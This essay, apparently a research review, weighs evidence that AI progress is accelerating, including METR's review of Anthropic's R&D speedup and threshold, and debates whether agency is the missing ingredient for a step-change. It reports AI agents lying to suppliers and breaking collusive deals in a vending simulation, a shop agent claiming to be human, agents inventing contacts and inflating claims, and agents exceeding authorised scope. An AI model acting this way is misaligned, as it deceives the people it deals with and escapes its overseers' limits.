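Someone who sees only the models a company releases may find a level shift where its staff see a slope change. In an invented example, a company's best model has been improving by 1 point a month, and in month 0 the pace doubles to 2 points. The company releases nothing for six months, then releases its best model without delay. After that, it takes longer to release each model, so each new public model is further behind the best one in the laboratory.

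| Month | Old trend | Best model in the laboratory | Best released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 106 | 112 | 112 |
| 8 | 108 | 116 | 114 |
| 10 | 110 | 120 | 116 |
| 12 | 112 | 124 | 118 |

To the public, the company appeared to jump 6 points above trend in month 6 and then return to 1 point a month. Inside the company, the lead over the old trend kept growing, from 6 points to 12. The delay has to grow to produce this difference, because a constant delay would only move the steeper line to a later date.

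Something like this seems to have happened at Anthropic. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone are consistent with Mythos being a one-time jump and the pace otherwise staying the same, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. METR calls the three recent unreleased models Models 2, 3 and 4. The Indian Express reports that their training ended between July and October, and Rodriguez says all three are better than any model the public has seen.

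Unreleased models can also distort a trend. Forecasters usually plot a public model at its release date. If they plot an unreleased one at the end of its training, it appears months earlier than it would by release date, and the line looks steeper. The line also looks steeper if the recent part of the record includes unreleased models and the older part does not. METR had at least one older unreleased model, from 2022. Outsiders can't tell how much these choices affect the 1.9 figure.

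Epoch's public series looks steady over the same months. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that the best public ECI score had grown by 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later, a rate of about 16 points a year. If the whole field had doubled its pace in October 2025, the gain between those two models should have been much larger.

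The series tracks the best score among released models from any developer, so a company that speeds up from behind does not affect it at first. Suppose the leader improves by 15 points a year, and a rival 10 points behind doubles its pace from 15 to 30. The rival needs eight months to catch up, and until then the record rises as before. The two comparisons also start at different times. Epoch's average of 14 points a year starts with o1-preview, so it treats the pace of reasoning models as normal, while METR's baseline starts six months earlier, in March 2024. Both findings can therefore be correct, because Anthropic's internal progress may have doubled while the best publicly available model improved at about the usual rate.

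### Anthropic's threshold

The difference between 1.9 and 2 would normally mean little in an estimate this rough, but it matters here because Anthropic committed itself to a threshold. Rodriguez describes the threshold as the point at which AI lets the company make two years of research progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its internal AI development.

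In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic stated that AI was significantly speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The confidential version was less definite. Brinsa reports that it gave a central estimate just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the numbers in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

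METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which METR treats as an early warning. According to KSL, METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the assessment as her colleagues' work, went further, concluding from her reading of it and of Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold.

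In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same kind of risk. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR criticised the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions. METR also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked that research could become much faster well before AI took it over completely.

How close 1.9 is to the threshold depends on how much of the speedup AI caused, because the AECI measures all of Anthropic's progress, while the threshold, as Rodriguez describes it, concerns only the part that AI causes. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, that contribution raises the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, and total progress would have to reach 2.25 times the old rate before AI alone accounted for a doubling. But 2.25 is also within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the measurement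 can't show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. A company that wants time to prepare would do better to act when crossing becomes plausible than to wait until the whole interval is above 2, since by then it could have crossed many months earlier.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on the day METR published, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace and its position relative to the threshold.

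### How a harness can imitate a jump

ARC-AGI-3 tests models in interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the test with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. It scored 99.9% with a harness that had features OpenAI designed to manage the model's record of what it had done so far. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, measured both scores and uses the lower one for comparisons with other models.

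The best earlier score was 30.2%, which Claude Opus 5 had reached in July, so the record on the Standard harness rose by 32.5 points in six weeks. A forecaster who put the 99.9% on the same graph would record a rise of almost 70 points, more than half of it due to the change of harness. The error is even larger on a scale like the ECI's, because the last few per cent of a test correspond to a large gain in capability. By the formula that Ho and colleagues use, applied to this test alone, the rise from 30.2% to 99.9% is nearly six times as large as the rise from 30.2% to 62.7%.

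Using many benchmarks reduces this error but does not remove it. Ho and colleagues point out that the scores they collected from outside sources generally come from different harnesses, even within one benchmark. If harnesses improve suddenly, the index can bend even though the models have not changed. A better harness may also raise older models' scores, which shrinks the new model's lead.

### One curve or a series of S-curves

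All these estimates compare a faster period with a slower one. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, doubt that the fast periods last. They suggest that each new technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then rapidly, then reaching a plateau. Several S-curves in a row may look like one long exponential.

They first fitted a single S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. Its steepest point, after which growth slows, fell on 6 June 2025. They also fitted a model that multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic ability of language models and one for reasoning. In this model, basic ability passed its steepest point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to do so in June 2026.

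The single S-curve fits the data much more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the error is calculated on actual horizon lengths, so the few longest horizons dominate it. METR fitted its curve to logarithms, which give a doubling the same weight at any length. The S-curve also has an extra parameter, and the researchers tested it on the same 15 models they fitted it to. They acknowledge the limits of these comparisons and present the plateau as a possibility, not a forecast.

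Results from later models have already ruled out the single S-curve. An S-curve of this type is at half its final height at its steepest point. The longest horizon in the researchers' data was just under three hours, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so a curve that was halfway up in June 2025 should level off at six hours or less. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview is at least 16 hours.

The idea of successive S-curves is harder to rule out. When two technologies are both in their early, exponential phase, their growth rates add up, and when one levels off, growth slows to the rate of the other. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first, then by a shrinking percentage, and finally stops, unless a new technology is added. AI that speeds up AI research could be that new technology, in which case Anthropic's acceleration would be the early part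 of a third curve. The early part of an S-curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential, so the scores so far can't show how long the acceleration will last. METR saw no evidence of a significant obstacle in the next 12 months but was not confident, because its view of the obstacles had changed several times during the assessment.

Epoch's comparison of eight curve shapes is not enough to settle the question either, because six of the shapes never slow down and the other two can bend downwards but not level off.

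The essay *METR Time Horizons*, by an outside observer of METR's data, gives a reason to expect one of the curves to flatten. It attributes the faster pace since 2024 to reinforcement learning, which began as a small share of training compute. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises a company's total compute by 9% if it starts at 1% of the total, but multiplies the total by 5.5 if it starts at half. The essay therefore predicts that progress will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's internal scores had not slowed by October 2026, but the predicted period extends to the end of 2027.

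## What agency means in an AI system

An AI system has agency to the extent that it can pursue a goal without a person directing each step. To do this, it has to find out what to do next, notice when something has gone wrong, and keep going for days or weeks. Most jobs require these abilities, but AI progress has sped up most clearly on well-specified tasks.

Suppose a company uses an AI system to collect unpaid invoices. Answering a single hard question about late-payment law takes intelligence. Looking up a customer's balance when an employee asks for it is tool use. The system shows agency if it discovers that an invoice went to a closed office, finds the new address, sends the invoice again and checks a week later whether the money has arrived. The company decides how much autonomy the system has, including whether it may email the customer without a manager's approval.

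The system needs no goals of its own for any of this, because the company supplied the goal. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science. One from 1997 does require an autonomous agent to pursue "its own agenda". Another, from 2023, requires only that the system's actions consistently further some goal over a long period, without anyone having specified its behaviour in advance. The 2023 definition suits paid work better, because an employer wants a worker who pursues the employer's goals.

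### Two published schemes

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade agents from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. Autonomy, as they use the word, is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy is how much an agent can change its surroundings, weighted by how much those surroundings matter, so a program that only plays a game scores lower than a robot. Goal complexity runs from pursuing one simple aim to breaking a large goal into many subgoals and balancing them. Generality is the range of tasks the agent has mastered. They graded four systems:

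| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Goal complexity comes closest to agency, but its scale is too coarse to show progress. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, already scores 4, and level 5 is for systems that can generate their own goals without limit. The levels describe the kind of goals a system can take on, not how often it achieves them, and the next model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, still lost money when Anthropic had it run a small shop. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also suggest measuring goal complexity by how long the same tasks take people, as METR's time horizon does, and that measure has no top level.

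*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sets out a scheme called Levels of AGI, which separates performance from autonomy. A system is "Competent" if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult, "Expert" at the 90th percentile, "Exceptional" at the 99th and "Superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. To be rated at a given level, a general system must reach it on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals one level below Competent, although these systems wrote short essays at the Competent level.

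These percentiles are weak evidence of agency unless the tasks are long. A model could reach the 90th percentile on thousands of one-hour tasks and still fail every project that lasts a month. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks a test should include. A follow-up from Google DeepMind, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), proposes a list of human cognitive abilities that such a test should cover.

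Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, which runs from no AI through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. Better performance makes the higher levels possible, but people choose the level. A driving school, for example, would still want its pupils to steer, even in a car that could drive itself. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* similarly treats autonomy as a design decision and grades it by the user's role, from operator to observer.

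Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition of autonomy as a capacity makes it harder to tell whether a model has improved or its supervision has been relaxed. Suppose a clerk approves every refund an agent handles, and the company then drops the approval step for refunds under $50. The agent now works alone for most of the day, so a forecaster who measured progress by the amount of unsupervised work would record a jump, even though the model hasn't changed.

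Their scheme is better on generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports their objection that Morris and colleagues sort systems only into narrow and general. A scale with steps in between can distinguish AlphaGo, which has mastered one game, from Waymo's car, which has mastered all the tasks involved in driving.

### Three open-ended jobs

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, speculated that language models could not yet do most remote work because they lacked long-term coherence, the ability to work on one thing for a long time without losing track of it. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson tried to isolate this ability by having models run a simulated vending machine. The models' performance often deteriorated over long runs, and because each subtask is very simple, a lack of intelligence on single questions would not explain the decline.

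Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which an agent runs the business for a simulated year and has to cope with hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the agent's final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs, which makes the test, estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000.

In July 2026, Andon Labs reported results from a variant in which three models run competing machines. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. That is less than a fifth of the human estimate, though the estimate is for a machine without AI competitors and isn't a person's actual earnings. A balance also doesn't show why an agent fell short, which could be because it forgot an order or because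 it kept perfect track of everything but set bad prices. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a newer test of this kind, notes that some evaluations now trace gains and losses to particular actions for this reason.

Anthropic and Andon Labs also tried the job with real goods. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shop in the company's San Francisco lunchroom, run by a version of Claude called Claudius. Willison's *Project Vend* reproduces part of its instructions, which were to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers. Claudius could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers on Slack. It found suppliers for unusual requests, but employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business.

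In the second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, loss-making weeks became rare and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic had switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and had also changed the harness. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, collect payment before ordering and set itself reminders. One of the most effective changes was a rule that Claudius had to research the price and delivery time before quoting either. Employees had also begun to tire of asking for discounts. The better financial results therefore don't show how much the newer models contributed.

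Customers could still exploit the shop if they tried. Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test the AI in their newsroom. Futurism reports that it bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran out of money. Anthropic concluded that the gap between "capable" and "completely robust" remained wide.

The AI Village gives agents more varied work. AI Digest, a group that tracks AI capabilities, gives each agent a computer, internet access, a Google account and access to a shared group chat, and sets a new goal every few weeks. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* covers 19 models and 16 goals between April and December of that year. With humans helping in the chat, the agents raised about $2,000 for charity and brought 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park. After the organisers closed the chat to humans, one agent's newsletter gained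 98 subscribers in a week, and the agents recruited 39 people for an experiment they designed themselves, though it had no control group.

Models from late 2025 did better than those from the spring. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 15 chess matches in the time Claude Sonnet 3.7 completed 8, and it built 18 exhibits for an online museum while Sonnet built 8. Tekofsky warns that these are not controlled measurements, because the Village has only one copy of each model, with its own accumulated memories, and agents often mislead one another.

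Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports that by 2026 the Village had grown to 27 agents working eight hours a day. On day 367, one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, announced that a new charity drive had raised $65 from two donors. This was an interim count, and the newer agents had rules against contacting strangers, so the $65 doesn't show that they were worse fundraisers than the 2025 agents. But it is a reason not to credit the earlier $2,000 to the agents alone.

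### The parts of agency and how they fail

Planning means choosing steps, putting them in a workable order, and leaving some out. The Village organisers once asked the agents how they might use a tool for asking humans to do physical tasks. One agent suggested a scavenger hunt. Within five minutes the agents had added time capsules, environmental sensors, surveys of public infrastructure and a launch across 24 time zones, and the project grew too large and collapsed. Kozobarich points out that each addition made sense given the one before. Nothing in the agents' process checked whether they could carry out the whole plan.

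An agent with a good plan still has to keep track of its goal. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 sometimes dropped the goals the Village organisers had set and worked on spreadsheets for weeks. In Project Vend, Anthropic added a second agent as Claudius's chief executive, and the two sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

An agent that works in an office must also operate ordinary software, most of it designed for people with a mouse and a screen. In the Village, Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks failing to list a product for sale because it kept clicking in the wrong place. Tekofsky thinks such agents would do better if they could send commands directly to a program. If so, direct access might prevent this failure without any change to the model.

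Gemini's failed clicks became a much bigger problem because it mistakenly recorded them in its memory as faults in the system. This made it quicker to assume a fault the next time, and it eventually published a plea for help from a "trapped AI". An agent has to find the right cause of an error to repair it, and a second agent does not always help. The agent acting as Claudius's chief executive ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, and it approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused to allow it.

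Memory is a weakness of this design, because a model can work only with the text in front of it. After every 40 actions, a Village agent chooses what to add to its memory file, and when the file grows too long, the agent replaces it with a summary. It tends to keep its conclusions and drop its doubts about them. In one project, the agents offered the charity Heifer International a website for checking eligibility for benefits, and the charity politely declined. The agents recorded the reply as evidence that the site was useful. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer's teams used the site to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries.

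To learn on the job, an agent has to use its memories as well as keep them. An employee who kept having to relearn the same lessons would need as much supervision in the tenth month as in the first. The Village agents wrote guides and lists of lessons but seldom reread them, and later had to relearn what they had written down.

Instructions also leave out most of what a worker needs to know. When the Village organisers asked for an empty inbox, Gemini 3 Pro archived every email at once, which met the request but defeated its purpose. An employee asked Claudius for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both shop agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 law forbids such contracts. Nobody had instructed Claudius to follow that law, and no list of instructions could include every such rule.

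Finally, an agent has to know when to stop and when to ask for help. Claude Sonnet 4.5, struggling with technical problems in the Village, repeatedly promised to make progress and then quit 80 minutes early. The organisers had to add automatic reminders for idle agents. Other agents kept producing documents long after the useful work was done. Morris and colleagues count knowing when to ask for help among the abilities general intelligence requires. But asking can cause delays, because people take time to answer. When the Village organisers set another event-planning goal in 2026, they put a human event organiser on call, and AI Digest told the agents to keep taking useful actions until she replied.

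An agent needs all of these abilities in one job, so a failure in one can waste good work in the others. In 2025, o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event, the other agents accepted that it existed, and the group lost more than eight hours as a result. The shop's price checks and the Village's reminders made up for some of these weaknesses, so a measure of agency should record how much the harness helps.

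### Hard cases for the definition

A backup script may copy a company's files every night for a week without anyone approving a step. It has complete autonomy for that job but almost no agency, because a programmer specified everything it does in advance. If the disk fills up, the script stops or follows whatever instruction the programmer wrote for that case. An agent could look for old copies to delete, or find space elsewhere and ask whether it may use it. How long a system runs unsupervised is therefore poor evidence of agency. A better test is whether it finds a way around an obstacle that nobody planned for.

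An AI that gives excellent advice but can't act is harder to classify. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast an AI that recommends trades with one that carries them out, and credit the second with more efficacy. But the adviser might have most of the abilities that agency requires and lack only tools. Suppose a person follows its every instruction and reports the results. If the adviser can then see a long project through, adjusting its plan as the reports come in, it already does the hard part, and the person is acting as its harness. Connecting it to software could then suddenly increase how much it gets done, without a new model. If it loses track of the project after ten reports, tools won't help much, as users of Auto-GPT found in 2023.

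The last case is an agent that keeps pursuing its goal outside the scope its users authorised. It meets the definition because it works through many steps and finds ways round obstacles, including those people put there on purpose. Some agents did this in 2026, so agency alone does not make work safe to delegate. A milder example came from the July vending competition. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 won after breaking 11 agreements with its competitors and lying to suppliers. The agreements were to fix prices, which real shops cannot lawfully do. The score depends only on money, so none of this lowered it.

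If the definition of agency included respect for scope, an agent that broke through a company's security to finish a task would count as having less agency than one too weak to try. A forecaster who relied on that definition would underestimate what the stronger agent could do. Morris and colleagues include a similar condition in their definition of autonomy, since their highest level assumes an AI that acts as its users intend and knows when to consult them.

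## The argument that agency is the missing ingredient

People who expect agency to bring the next step-change usually reason in four steps:

1. Models already have the knowledge and reasoning that much paid work needs.
2. This ability earns little until a system also has agency, because the two are complements: the more there is of one, the more the other is worth.
3. Developers could add agency quickly.
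4. Adding it would therefore produce a jump in usefulness.

The first two premises would explain why models do so much better on exams than on paid projects. The forecast of a jump depends on premise 3, because someone could accept the first two and still expect the gap to close gradually over ten years.

A simple formula shows how two complements work together. Suppose that ability and agency each run from 0 to 1, and that

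usefulness = ability × agency

If usefulness is ability multiplied by agency, a model with an ability of 0.9 and an agency of 0.1 has a usefulness of 0.09. Raising its ability by 0.1, to the maximum, brings its usefulness to 0.10. Raising its agency by 0.1 instead brings it to 0.18, a gain nine times as large. If usefulness were the average of the two, either improvement would add the same amount.

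Even so, the formula does not imply a jump. If agency rises by 0.01 a month, usefulness rises by 0.009 a month and takes ten months to double. Usefulness would jump only if agency rose suddenly or if buyers of the work responded suddenly to a gradual change.

### The drop-in remote worker

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the strongest version of the argument in June 2024, in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that in GPT-4 "the raw intelligence is (mostly) there", but that obvious restrictions kept the model from applying it. He called removing them "unhobbling". For example, people used to have language models answer hard maths problems immediately. Researchers then got the models to write out their steps, which made them much better at maths without teaching them any more of it.

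Aschenbrenner supported this with figures. GPT-4 alone solved about 2% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test of real software repairs, but 14% to 23% when run in the harness of Devin, an early coding agent. On METR's agent tasks, the same underlying model scored 5% in its raw form, 20% as OpenAI first released it, and nearly 40% with further training, tools and a better harness.

He thought GPT-4 still lacked three things. The first was onboarding, since the model was like a smart new employee five minutes after arriving, who has not yet read the company's documents or talked to any colleagues. Models that could take in very long texts might solve this. The second was time to think. GPT-4 could use only a few hundred tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes, before its reasoning became incoherent. At 100 tokens a minute, his guess at the speed of human thought, that is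 a few minutes of work, while several million tokens would be months. A small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough to teach a model to plan and catch its own errors over that much work. The third was the ability to use a computer as a person does, with email, video calls and ordinary software.

Aschenbrenner expected these changes to produce something like a drop-in remote worker by the end of 2027, an AI system that a company could use for a computer-based job with no more adaptation than a new employee needs. He added that the base model would probably have to be somewhat better than GPT-4, and that the changes might fall short and leave people with "merely expert chatbots".

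Aschenbrenner's argument for a jump in economic value allows for agency to improve gradually. To get much out of a half-capable agent, a company has to spend time rebuilding how it works. A drop-in worker would require little rebuilding. Suppose a company needs two years to rebuild its invoicing around today's agents, and an agent that needs no rebuilding arrives in 18 months. The company goes from almost no benefit to nearly the full benefit at once, even if agents improved steadily. Aschenbrenner called this a "sonic boom", and claimed only that the jump "could be somewhat discontinuous". His version replaces premise 3 with a claim that is easier to defend, that agents improve faster than companies can reorganise.

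Models gained time to think first. OpenAI released o1-preview three months after the essay, and time horizons have since grown to many hours. Agents can now use a computer too, though they still struggle with software designed for people. Onboarding has improved least. Aschenbrenner hoped that very long inputs would solve it, and a model that could take in a million tokens already existed when he wrote. But models still missed details scattered across a project's messages on AA-Briefcase, and clients would have rejected most of the best system's work on the Remote Labor Index. These results are well short of a drop-in worker, though the forecast runs to the end of 2027.

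Two retrospectives have graded the essay as a whole. *How did Leopold do?* (2026), whose analysis was mostly done by Claude, judged revenue the clearest miss. Aschenbrenner had predicted an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, and the best figure in March was $60 billion. That is weak evidence about agency, since the deadline had not passed and revenue also depends on prices and on how quickly firms buy. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), which an AI model also helped to write, graded eight predictions in June. It rated three as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade and one as clearly wrong. The wrong prediction, that open-source models would fade, has no bearing on unhobbling.

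### What else might be missing

Premise 1 fails if paid work also needs some further ability that models lack. If the formula includes a third factor for that ability, set at 0.2, the model's usefulness falls from 0.09 to 0.018, and even perfect agency would raise it only to 0.18. Critics have proposed several candidates for this factor.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, is a prominent advocate of the view that AI needs to learn on the job. Suppose a new clerk and an AI agent each make 20 mistakes in their first month. The agent might look like the better hire on the first day, because it knows more. But the clerk halves her mistakes every month, so by the sixth she makes fewer than one. The agent keeps making 20 a month unless somebody finds the cause of each mistake and writes a rule against it, as Anthropic did when it made Claudius check prices before quoting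 them. Without such fixes, the agent makes 240 mistakes over a year, while the clerk makes about 40.

Learning of this kind happens at different speeds. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* distinguishes getting better at selling a product over 500 sales pitches from finding an approach to a hard problem after struggling with it for several days. The essay suggests that continuous learning would probably require a breakthrough as big as reasoning models. If that is right, improving the harness will not produce continuous learning.

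Another candidate for the missing ingredient is practice in each separate field. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that AI systems become good at whatever they have had the chance to practise. He cites Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for training models. According to Reed, the company says one engineer spends a week on each environment to correct a single failure in a leading model. He also quotes Patel's interpretation that AI companies build in skills one at a time because they expect their models to keep generalising poorly.

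Programming suits this approach because the internet is full of actual code. For most other jobs, Reed points out, the internet has descriptions and advice but no record of the steps people take to do the work. For example, Claude can write persuasively about strategy in the card game Dominion without being much good at playing it. Algorithms that learn more from each example would not help where there are no examples. Companies would have to collect examples by putting AI to work in real businesses, and could do so only as fast as those businesses operate. Reed admits that his claim about what data the companies hold is partly a guess.

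The economist Robin Hanson made a related argument in November 2026 on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He argues that a country would not get rich by training its people mainly in mathematics and selling mathematical advice to the world, because demand is small and the skill doesn't carry over enough to other work. He traces the disagreement to what makes some people smarter than others, which could be a few general tricks for learning anything or better mental hardware for applying a large inherited library of particular skills. Hanson favors the hardware explanation, so he expects that even a runaway improvement in AI's mathematics and coding would take decades to spread through the economy.

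The Remote Labor Index is some evidence against this view, because its top score rose quickly even though many of its projects are design work, not programming. But AI companies may have trained their models on similar work, so the rise doesn't show that skill carried over from programming. A better test would be to look at how many fields a single release improves. If general agency is the missing ingredient, one advance should help in many fields at once, including some for which nobody built a practice environment. If every field needs its own practice, programming, accounting and law will become worth handing over to AI at different times, perhaps years apart, and no single release will be a step-change for the economy.

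The last candidate is judgement, the ability to tell good work from bad when no rule decides which is which. Suppose an agent drafts 20 marketing plans, of which one is good. If it can't tell them apart and picks one at random, it delivers the good plan 5% of the time. If it judges each plan correctly 90% of the time, it approves an average of 0.9 good plans and 1.9 bad ones, so only about a third of the plans it approves are good, and drafting 200 plans instead of 20 does not change that proportion.

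A coding agent is in a better position because it can run its code against tests. With a perfect test and the same 5% chance of success on each attempt, it has a 64% chance of succeeding within 20 attempts and is almost certain to succeed within 200. Persistence helps a great deal when a worker can recognise success, but otherwise adds very little. Being able to test code may explain why agents became useful in programming first, though Reed's account of the available data also explains it.

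### Whether a harness already supplies agency

Some critics of premise 2 accept that models lack something important but deny that it is agency. A simple harness can keep a model working towards a goal, as Auto-GPT's did in 2023. On this view, persistence has been easy to achieve since then, and poor-quality steps held agents back, especially poor judgement about which line of work to continue.

Aschenbrenner's figures show that the harness matters more than this suggests. Devin's harness made GPT-4 at least seven times as successful at software repairs. But GPT-4 with Devin's harness still failed on more than three quarters of the problems, so the loop and the tools were not enough. Claude Code had been on sale for nine months before Opus 4.5 made it reliable enough for Willison's everyday work.

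Much of the dispute comes from how much people include in "agency". If it means only persistence with tools, developers can add it quickly and premise 3 is true. But premise 2 is then doubtful, because Auto-GPT combined this kind of agency with GPT-4's knowledge and earned almost nothing. If agency also includes planning, memory, learning from mistakes and knowing when a result is good enough, premise 2 is plausible. Learning and judgement then count as parts of the missing ingredient rather than alternatives to it. But nobody has shown that developers can add all of these quickly, so premise 3 becomes doubtful.

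The argument works only if both premises are true under the same meaning of agency. A writer can easily defend premise 2 with the broad meaning and premise 3 with the narrow one without noticing the change. Aschenbrenner mostly avoids this because he lists what he thinks is missing and suggests how developers might supply each item. His list includes context about the employer and error correction, so he means something broad, and his case for speed depends on the guess that a little reinforcement learning would help a lot.

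### Whether weaker versions come first

In *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano argues that somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first. This is also a reason to doubt that any decisive ingredient will arrive suddenly, because the worse version will already be worth using. If an ability is very valuable, developers will accept a slower or more expensive system to get some of it early. Christiano applies the same reasoning to investment. If a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to spend half as much on an AI that could "merely radically transform" the world.

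Applied to agency, his argument implies that a jump would require an unusual sequence of events. Developers would have to badly want agents, fail to make even poor ones that people would pay for, and then quickly make good ones.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects a much more abrupt transition, replied to *Takeoff speeds* section by section in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He writes that after any breakthrough, people can look back and find earlier systems that foreshadowed it, but he objects that a system with 95% of the technology may have far less than 10% of the effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these were not just slightly slower aeroplanes. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins, but only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other methods.

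He makes the same point about AI that improves itself, using the physics of a nuclear chain reaction. The reaction's course depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average. If the number is 0.999, a million neutrons dwindle to about 45 after 10,000 generations. If it is 1.001, they grow to about 22 billion. A difference of 0.2% decides whether the reaction dies out or explodes. But the comparison only works if each generation produces the next. An agent that gets slightly better at collecting invoices does not produce a better agent by doing so, so the comparison applies much more to AI research than to ordinary office work.

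Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about what the difference between humans and chimpanzees implies for AI. Human brains differ fairly little from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans build nuclear plants. Christiano argues that evolution was not selecting for anything like that ability, whereas AI developers aim at usefulness all the time, so their intermediate systems should be useful too. Yudkowsky answers that, whatever evolution was selecting for, the human case proves that a small design change can open up many kinds of work at once. He is right that this makes a jump possible, but the human case is much weaker evidence about whether developers will find such a change before they have spent years selling weaker agents.

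Yudkowsky thinks it "very plausibly true" that the first AI with general ability will be weaker than a human, but he denies that this guarantees a gap of several years between the weak version and the strong one. Whether progress counts as discontinuous therefore depends less on whether weaker agents exist than on how long they are around before the strong ones and how much of the value they already provide.

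AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* lists arguments for a jump, with a reply to each. The argument that best fits agency is about uneven skills. To replace a person at a task, a system needs a minimum level of every skill involved, and by the time it reaches that level in its weakest skill, it may be far better than people at the others. For example, a self-driving car may notice bicycles much better than a human driver does by the time it is safe enough to allow on the road. Similarly, an employer who finally gets an agent with adequate follow-through would also get its expert knowledge of law, medicine and forty languages.

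AI Impacts replies that a system seldom has to replace a person all at once. People can get some of the benefit earlier by using it for the parts of a job it does well. This reply is good when those parts are easy to separate from the rest, but weaker when explaining a part to the system and checking the result takes as long as doing the work.

Two of the other arguments are less convincing in the case of agency. One is that agency may depend on a single simple idea that somebody will find all at once. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, and few of them caused discontinuities. The simplest idea for agency, a loop with tools, has been public since 2023. The other argument is that the first true agent may start at a high level on some new measure, much as the first aeroplane was already 40 feet wide. AI Impacts replies that measures people care about are rarely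 new. Businesses knew what it cost to collect a debt long before AI could help, and an agent that suddenly changed that cost would break an old trend. None of the arguments convinced AI Impacts, but it treats the question as open because many thinkers disagree.

### What programmers reported in December 2025

Coding agents offer the best test of premise 3 so far, and their measured gains came over many releases. The longest 50% time horizon that METR had measured roughly quadrupled during 2025 and has more than quadrupled since. Growth seems to have sped up after November 2025, but no single model raised the horizon from minutes to days.

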